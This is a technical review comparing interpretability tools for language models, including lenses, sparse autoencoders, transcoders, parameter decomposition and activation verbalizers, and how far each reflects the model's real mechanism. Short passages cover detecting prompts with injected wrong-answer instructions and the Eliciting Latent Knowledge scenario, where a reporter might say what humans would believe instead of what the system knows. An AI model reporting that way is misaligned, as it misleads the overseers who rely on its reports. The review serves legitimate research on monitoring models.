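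A lens could predict the model's output well by using features that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues tested for this. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

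A second test replaced the contents of the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The lens's probabilities tended to shift in similar ways to the model's, and the match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer of Pythia 160M.

These are good results, but both tests concern the final output. A lens could pass them by using the same evidence as the model to reach the same answer, without showing the model's intermediate steps.

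### Looking for a word the model never says

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on those steps. The researchers assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They cover two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it.

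They chose one token position in each prompt and checked whether the intermediate appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They repeated this for many values of k and combined the results into a score that reaches 1 if the intermediate always ranks first.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the evocative passages, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on the evocative passages and the couplets. In those two sets, the lens reads the activation where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

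One of the factual prompts asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The table gives each lens's top token, with depth on a scale from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 38 | "color" | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" |
| Above about 58 | "Mars", then "red" | "Mars", then "red" | "red" |

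The logit lens finds the planet just as well as the Jacobian lens does, but misses the earlier stage. The tuned lens gives the right answer throughout but doesn't show how the model got there, although "Mars" appears further down its list at some layers. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens shows a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens shows the next letter of the sequence.

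The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is the best predictor at every depth. The Jacobian lens is the worst, and does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

### Why the best predictor recovers the least

Up to a depth of about 33, the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity. When the researchers removed the constant b, the lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's, which are noise at these depths. The tuned lens's advantage in early layers therefore comes almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text. A constant can help because some tokens are much more common than others. A lens that always output the average frequency of each token would have a lower loss than one that output noise, but its output would contain no information about the activation.

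From a depth of about 38, the tuned lens responds to the prompt but skips ahead to the answer. The paper attributes this to the lens detecting what kind of token the answer will be and then giving the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at depth 38 might be only a common colour, rather than a sign that the model already represents Mars. Repeating the test with a blue planet would help distinguish these possibilities.

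A trained lens can lower its loss by skipping ahead to the model's output, even if it predicts that output from something the model doesn't use. Suppose the model's score for "red" is u, which the model fetches from an earlier token. The activation under study contains another number, y, which has no effect on the score. Both are +1 or −1, equally often, and they agree in 90% of texts. The best linear prediction of u from y is 0.8y, so a lens trained to match the output will learn to read "red" from y. The Jacobian lens gets nothing from y, because the derivative of the score with respect to y is zero.

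The two approaches give the same answer under some conditions. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative equals the matrix that best predicts the output by linear regression if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the output depends only on them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a version of this lemma to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how far they diverge when the conditions fail. The example above breaks the second condition because the output depends on an earlier token.

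The comparison is also imperfectly controlled because the two lenses have different targets. The tuned lens is trained on the next token alone, while the Jacobian lens averages effects on the current and all later positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to one position only mildly outperform the logit lens on these tests. Much of the Jacobian lens's lead may therefore come from including later positions. A trained lens could also do this, but the comparison doesn't include one that does.

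The scoring may add to the gap. An intermediate counts as recovered if it reaches the top k at any layer, which favours a lens whose readings change with depth over one that shows the answer at every layer. The prompts also deliberately exclude cases where the word of interest is the output. The tuned lens is more useful for finding out how early a model settles on its answer.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompts containing an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. They recorded how the lens's probabilities for each possible answer changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, then applied an outlier detector to these records. On five of nine tasks, the detector separated the injected prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and it usually did much worse with the logit lens. But a method that only measures how unusual a middle-layer activation is did equally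 well on those five tasks, so the lens wasn't necessary.

### Deleting and swapping intermediates

A lens can show the right word even when its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses. To test for this, the researchers deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate and measured how much the model's output changed. On the factual questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting either of the other lenses' directions.

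They also swapped the intermediate answers in two-step questions. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how strongly the activation pointed along the lens's "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two values. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps with the Jacobian lens produced the answer that matched the new intermediate 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other two lenses worked substantially less often on all three models.

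These swaps could succeed only because the "ant" direction overlaps with the direction for "6", so that swapping in "ant" also pushes the model towards "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at the same depths. On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than the answer swap, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

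The logit and tuned lenses both did well when Bhalla and colleagues used them to steer models towards topics such as coffee, so Barez and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they describe these lenses as mainly decoding tools of little use for interventions. In the steering test, though, the aim was to make a model say a particular word. Changing a word that the model uses but doesn't say is a harder test, and the Jacobian lens has a clearer lead there.

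Its directions still don't work for everything. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for facts such as a country's capital or language. The model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, so either the model handles small numbers some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

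### Noise in the early layers

The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the network. An experiment that doesn't use the lens suggests that the model itself changes at about that depth. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the proportions. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend passed a threshold, then switched sharply to the other.

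The earlier layers may still contain something a lens could read, since a variant called the R-lens finds more there. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, the R-lens leaves the model's computation unchanged and alters only how derivatives pass back through it. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. The R-lens isn't trained to match an output, so it still counts as a method built only from the model's own weights.

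The R-lens's developers give the example of a prompt containing "Verona". At that token, the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th. On nearly all the models they tested, deleting the R-lens's directions also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than deleting the Jacobian lens's directions did. At least some of the noise in early layers must therefore come from the Jacobian lens and not from a lack of readable content. The R-lens did not improve readings on the smallest models. Its better results elsewhere are a little surprising, since its matrix is no longer the model's true average derivative.

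### Information outside the lens's directions

The Jacobian lens accounts for little of an activation, even in the layers where it works best. The researchers rebuilt activations from a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, using only positive amounts of each. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. The lens directions explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

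A component with a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's answers. For each two-step question, the researchers averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, which gave them a direction for that concept without using the lens. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space content at its original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

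Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 is given a Spanish passage and asked to name a famous author in that language, it answers Gabriel García Márquez. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" along the lens's directions changes the answer to Victor Hugo. But when the task is to continue the passage, the same swap has no effect, and the model continues in Spanish. The lens shows "Spanish" in both cases, so a word can appear in a reading without affecting the task.

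The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at roughly the right place, so it must be keeping track of the length. Yet numbers appear in the lens only when someone asks how long the line is.

It is also somewhat unclear what it means for the lens to find a concept. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compares a concept's rank in the lens's list with the amount of its direction needed to rebuild the activation. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the second was exactly zero for 90.9% of activations. Results about the J-space therefore don't necessarily apply to the lists of words that people usually read.

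### Concepts longer than one token

On a question that requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens can show only the token "phot". The template lens handles whole words by fitting a direction for each word w to passages that lead up to it:

direction for w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ_w is the average activation just before w, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ describes how activations vary. The inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. This is a standard formula for separating two groups, here the contexts where w comes next and all other contexts.

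On 126 questions whose intermediate answers were one to four tokens long, the template lens did about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the intermediate answers got longer. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German".

The fitting also explains why the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer. It is fitted on contexts where a word is about to appear, so anything that tends to precede the word can become part of that word's direction, whether or not the model uses it. A few words also came up on many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them from the vocabulary.

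*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares the template lens on open models with a new method, the Concept Lens, which needs much less fitting. The Concept Lens starts with the tokens a Jacobian lens or R-lens finds, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidates such as "black hole". It then prompts the model to keep a candidate in mind while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris, and records the activations on that sentence. From these activations, the method gets a direction for the whole phrase and compares it with the original activation.

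The table gives results for 2,400 questions whose intermediates are several tokens long. A swap is clean if it brings the new answer into the model's top ten and pushes the old one out.

| Model | Intermediate in top ten: template lens | Intermediate in top ten: Concept Lens | Clean swaps: template lens | Clean swaps: Concept Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 38.2% |
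| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 37.4% | 4.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 2.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.9% | 23.1% | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.5% | 46.5% | 9.8% | 59.0% |

(The Concept Lens results are for the version that uses the Jacobian lens.)

The template lens reads intermediates poorly mostly because its vocabulary lacks them. Even a list of 38,400 concepts, three times the usual size, contained only 25.7% of the intermediates. When the researchers added the right concept to the list, the template lens put it in the top ten 67.5% to 80.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% to 98.8% for the Concept Lens. Vocabulary doesn't explain the template lens's poor swaps, because the researchers chose the concepts to swap in advance.

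Using the R-lens instead of the Jacobian lens raised the Concept Lens's reading scores by 15 to 24 percentage points but made little difference to its swaps. Much of the gain came from suggesting the right candidates more often.

Some of the Concept Lens's answer may come from the text, because the model sees the original question when it suggests candidates. Given the question and the correct first token, the model completed the right concept 89.9% of the time. The comparison with the activation limits this problem, and the method's choices changed when the researchers kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation. They acknowledge that the model may not represent the expected intermediate on every question, so some apparent misses could be correct.

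### Replications on open models

The best-known lens comparison used Anthropic's own models, and one informal attempt to repeat it on GPT-2 seemed to fail. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two were one place apart.

That test mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three on this kind of measure in Anthropic's original paper. The test didn't check for unspoken intermediates or include any swaps.

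The Jacobian lens also did worse on a second measure, which tested how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because the Jacobian lens's matrix includes effects on later positions. Still, predicting the exact words of a text isn't the same as showing a concept that the model is using, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

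The GPT-2 test also shows that next-token scores can be misleading. When all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian matrix's entries were set to zero, the lens scored higher than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it listed only commas, spaces and other common tokens, and only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts. It gained its advantage as the tuned lens does in early layers, by favouring common tokens regardless of the text.

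Tests for intermediates give different results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, repeats them on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. In its results, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on the two hardest sets (0.039 for the Jacobian lens and 0.031 for the logit lens on poetry, and 0.053 and 0.003 on association). A model this small may not form many of the intermediates.

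The review of Anthropic's paper reports that its core claims replicated on Qwen3.6 27B, including that swapping an intermediate changed the answer. On some prompts, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the evidence that the model uses the intermediate first is weaker there than on Claude. Qwen3.6 27B also had by far the fewest clean swaps in the Concept Lens tests.

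How much the Jacobian matrix adds also depends on the model's design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass the residual stream through the same layers several times. One model's task was to keep a sport in mind without naming it, and it wrote about a boot striking a sphere. Partway through the network, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already listed the right word at every layer, and the Jacobian lens only made it stand out more. Huginn's residual stream seems to stay close to the output format throughout, so a correction, trained or untrained, adds much less.

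## Do sparse dictionaries and transcoders match the model's mechanism?

What an SAE or a transcoder learns depends on the training texts and the sparsity penalty as well as on the model. An entry that responds to the word "small" may reflect something the model learned, or only that every "small" starts from the same embedding. One way to tell is to train an SAE on an untrained model.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

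*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the saved weights from before training |
| Randomised | They redrew every weight matrix at random, keeping its trained mean and variance |
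| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 entries sampled from each SAE, basing each description on passages that activated the entry. The same model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the entry.

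On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap in description scores was wider on the smallest models. The SAEs also rebuilt activations from trained and random models about equally well in many settings.

The entries looked different in the random networks and the trained model. In the random networks, one entry responded to "small" and another to "tasks". A third responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though its description was about people with authority over something. In the trained model, an entry in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

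To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each entry's activity across tokens. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. The noise control also had high entropy, but its descriptions explained little, so high entropy isn't a good sign by itself. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

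A random network can produce readable dictionary entries because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose an embedding is a sparse mixture of components, x = D z, where most coefficients in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W x = (W D) z. This changes the components' directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the components. Random nonlinear layers may even add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs.

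These results undermine the description score more than they undermine SAEs. The score counts a single-token detector as a success, and such detectors are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the results valid but thought the automatic scoring procedure partly explained them.

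### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

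An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that don't match the true features. When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth kind, which keeps exactly the k strongest entries for each activation, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth kind recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

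The researchers then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with some parts fixed at random values. The table gives results for one type of SAE. The second column of scores measures how well a single entry can identify a concept, such as a text's language. The third measures whether swapping entries changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
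|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE in the second row also did almost as well as the fully trained one on automatic descriptions (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

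This seems right, but the partly random SAEs did not match the fully trained one as closely as the paper suggests. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the one with fixed decoder directions scores only 0.05 above it. At layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at that layer. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the paper's 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

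The SAE in the second row is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The paper calculates that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting points. But a direction can carry information about a feature without matching it. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point, and the encoder has no such constraint.

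Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681, so the decoder doesn't need much freedom. Ordinary SAEs may not use much either. After 5% of training, one already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also finds problems with SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its measures failed several checks, and the others were noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed. A new SAE should at least clearly beat a version of itself with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues did not run this comparison on transcoders.

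### How a transcoder can copy the output by another route

Olah shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism, using a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. The layer needs two units per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data. The input p had 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. When p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such unit, so the transcoder had memorised something the layer computes.

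The sparsity penalty favours memorising because recognising p takes one active feature, while computing the answer for p takes three. In Olah's experiments, the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether memorising features formed.

The problem appears in a simplified version with three inputs, where the transcoder's memorising feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to all three outputs. The ordinary features must then stay off when the input is p, so the one for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the other two change in the same way.

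| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If inputs like (1, 1, 0) are rare in the training data, the transcoder has a very low loss. But its explanation of the repeated input and its predictions for unfamiliar inputs are wrong.

Derivatives can reveal the problem even on the repeated input, where the outputs match. Raise the first number from 1 to 1.1. The layer returns (1.1, 1, 1), because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because its one active feature responds to the sum. Their Jacobians are

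layer: (1 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 1)

transcoder: (1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1)

with slashes between rows. Olah therefore adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. Calculating whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so training compares their effects on random vectors instead. For v = (1, −1, 0), the layer's Jacobian gives (1, −1, 0) and the transcoder's gives (0, 0, 0), so the mismatch still shows.

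This works because a ReLU layer's Jacobian at a given input is a sum over its active units, where each unit contributes the product of its output and input weights. The Jacobian depends only on the function the layer computes, so reordering the units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change it.

In the toy model, the new penalty removed the memorising feature, though some ordinary features stayed slightly distorted. But a transcoder could reduce the penalty without matching the mechanism, by using barely active features with large weights, which change its derivatives while hardly affecting sparsity. Matching the real layer's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because superposition adds small effects to it that aren't part of the mechanism. Olah presents all this as preliminary. A memorising feature can also be correct, since language models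 do memorise some texts.

### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by leaving out steps. Suppose a model's input describes an animal that spins webs. Layer 1 turns this into "spider", and layer 2 turns "spider" into "eight". A faithful transcoder would have one feature for each step. But a cross-layer feature can write to later layers, so a single "spins webs" feature in layer 1 could write "spider" to layer 1's output and "eight" directly to layer 2's output. Both outputs would be correct, yet the explanation would show "spider" contributing nothing to "eight". If a researcher then replaced "spider" with "ant" between the layers, the transcoder would still predict "eight", while the model would switch to "six".

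The training loss favours this shortcut. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature costs

tanh(c × length of d × strength)

where d is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Take c and both strengths as 1, and let each decoder vector have length 1. Two separate features cost 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. The shortcut has one feature with a joined vector of length √2, and costs tanh(1.41), or 0.89. Writing to an extra layer is much cheaper than activating an extra feature.

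For the Copenhagen prompt in Ameisen and colleagues' study, ordinary transcoders may have added steps that the model doesn't take. In their graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through several layers. The graph from cross-layer transcoders doesn't show this exchange. Its average path from prompt to answer has 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. Comparing the two graphs can't settle whether the model takes the extra steps. A researcher would have to block the exchange in the model itself and see whether the answer changes.

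Shorter paths have an advantage, because one missing feature in a long path can make it impossible to trace the explanation back to the prompt. On a prompt about patent examiners, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with ordinary ones. But this score doesn't measure whether the explanation skips steps, and skipping them may even raise the score by leaving fewer places for errors to enter.

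### How well replacement models predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model. On 20 prompts, they deleted every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because if feature A writes along the direction that feature B reads, deleting A must reduce B as long as attention stays fixed. When a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, the more informative test is whether deleting A changes C and the word as predicted.

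In a broader experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the real model and the local replacement model, then compared how their later activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over the following layers, the directions of the shifts gradually diverged, but their sizes could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors are responsible. They also held attention fixed in both models, so the experiment doesn't test whether attention heads would have attended to different words.

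Ordinary transcoders predicted the direction of the shifts about as well. Their errors were smaller after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries they grew slightly faster after that.

The case studies also provide better evidence about the direction of effects than about their size. In one, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing a "say A" feature at −1 had little effect, and the researchers had to strengthen the suppression to −5 to see one. They also often changed whole groups of features together and chose the layer where the intervention worked best. A graph could pass these tests by being broadly right, even if many of its details were wrong.

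### Splitting the model's own weights

Parameter decomposition builds the explainer out of the target model's weights, which is meant to prevent the explainer from substituting its own mechanism. It treats all the network's parameters as one long vector and splits this vector into components of the same length. Training determines the split, so this is still a trained explainer, but its components must add up to the original model's parameters.

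*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original parameters.
- Minimality requires the k components that matter most on a given input to reproduce the network's output, and some of its hidden activations, without the rest.
- Simplicity penalises components that spread over more layers than necessary or have a higher rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

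For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds the top k components together and runs the network again with only those parameters.

The sum alone doesn't determine the split. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, so its weight matrix is (1 0 / 0 1). One split has a component for each number:

(1 0 / 0 0) + (0 0 / 0 1)

Another is

(½ ½ / ½ ½) + (½ −½ / −½ ½)

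On the input (1, 0), the first split needs only one component, while the second needs both. The minimality loss favours the first split if the two numbers are rarely on together, and the second if they are always equal or always opposite. The choice of components therefore depends on the training data, even though their total doesn't.

In one of the small superposition networks from Elhage and colleagues, the method found components that each corresponded to one feature. This is a good result because superposition makes such weights hard to read directly. However, the test was easy, since the researchers knew which features to expect.

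The original losses don't rule out memorisation. Suppose a layer copies three numbers and often receives (1, 1, 1). Three ordinary components would copy one number each. Add a component M whose nine entries are all ⅓, and another, −M, that cancels it. The components still sum exactly to the original matrix, but M alone can produce the correct output for (1, 1, 1), so only one component needs to be active instead of three. The simplicity loss discourages unnecessary components but doesn't always prevent them.

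*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, sets a stricter requirement. Every subset of components that includes the important ones must produce the output. M fails this requirement because adding −M to it gives (0, 0, 0), and adding the component that copies the first number gives (2, 1, 1). The requirement therefore excludes explanations that work only when the other components are switched off in a particular way.

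Another weakness of the earlier method is how it chooses active components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes this as an estimate based on gradients, and a component's gradient can be zero even when a larger change to that component would matter. Someone also has to choose k, although some inputs probably need more mechanisms than others.

Scale remains a serious obstacle. If every component is as long as the full parameter vector, 1,000 components for an 8-billion-parameter model require 8 trillion numbers. Restricting components to rank one reduces the storage for each component of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 16.8 million numbers to 8,192. Goodfire has decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, so the approach can go beyond toy networks, but that model is about a hundredth the size of the largest Pythia model in the SAE experiments.

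## Do trained describers report the model or their own knowledge?

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a general difficulty with training one network to report what another represents. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. The system represents the theft, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The researchers want a reporter, a network that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

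People can label only the training examples they understand. On those examples, a reporter that translates the system's state gives the right answers, but so does one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both have the same loss, so training could produce either. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when a reporter would be most useful.

Verbalizers could fail in a similar way. LatentQA decoders and activation oracles learn from answers that someone could mostly work out from text, so training may reward them for recovering the text and answering from it.

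This is hard to test because nobody can look up what an activation represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that any experiment that labels descriptions of activations as true or false must solve this problem or make assumptions that avoid it. Researchers usually work around it by checking claims about the input text, or by planting a fact in the target model and testing whether the verbalizer reports it.

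### A baseline that reads only the text

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers need the target model's activations. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier research on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. A LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes answered from the target model's activations. The baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model, received only the input text and the question.

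| Target model and verbalizer | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had many attempts. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs.

Results on individual questions differ from the averages. On Llama, the LatentQA decoder did better than the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a food's country of origin (0.45 against 0.58). The decoder may well be using the activations, but a high score on these questions is not evidence that it found anything the target model had computed, because a model with only the text scores just as high.

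Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could recover the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a passage from Llama's layer 15 activations. They then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step method averaged 0.64 on the six sets with activations from every token, the same as the LatentQA decoder, and at best 0.31 with a single activation. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with all its attempts, but only about 0.1 with one attempt from the same layer.

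The paper slightly overstates this result. It says text recovery is always better than verbalization when both use a single layer, but the LatentQA decoder named the athlete's sport 83% of the time from layer 15, compared with 76% from recovered text.

### When the two models know different facts

A fairer test needs facts that the target model knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then asked verbalizers about each person's country, favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. They made three versions of the biographies. In the first, the details fit the person's name, so someone with a typically Italian name might come from Italy. In the second, they shuffled the same details among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the details.

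| Average accuracy for Llama | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled details | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time when the biographies' details fit the names, and 3% of the time after the details were shuffled. The verbalizers' answers for the shuffled biographies matched the original details better than the shuffled details the target model had learned, so the verbalizers were apparently guessing from the names. Patchscopes was still right 12% of the time after shuffling, mainly on sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and it had many attempts.

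Li and colleagues also taught the verbalizer the made-up details, this time with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question.

| What the target model had learned | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The made-up details | 35% | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | 37% | 27% |

Both verbalizers did about as well as before when the target knew nothing. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have failed. The two rows come from separate experiments and aren't perfectly matched, but they show no sign that the target's knowledge contributed. Patchscopes has this problem without any training as a verbalizer, so the problem isn't specific to trained explainers.

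The experiments cover only 8-billion-parameter models and short factual answers. The made-up details may also have been hard to find, since a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25% on them. Activation oracles have done better on a different kind of planted fact. Karvonen and colleagues used one to find a secret word that a fine-tuned model never states, which is hard to explain by text recovery. The oracle may have succeeded because the secret was an ordinary word it already knew how to name, while the verbalizer would have had to learn a new word from an activation to report the made-up details.

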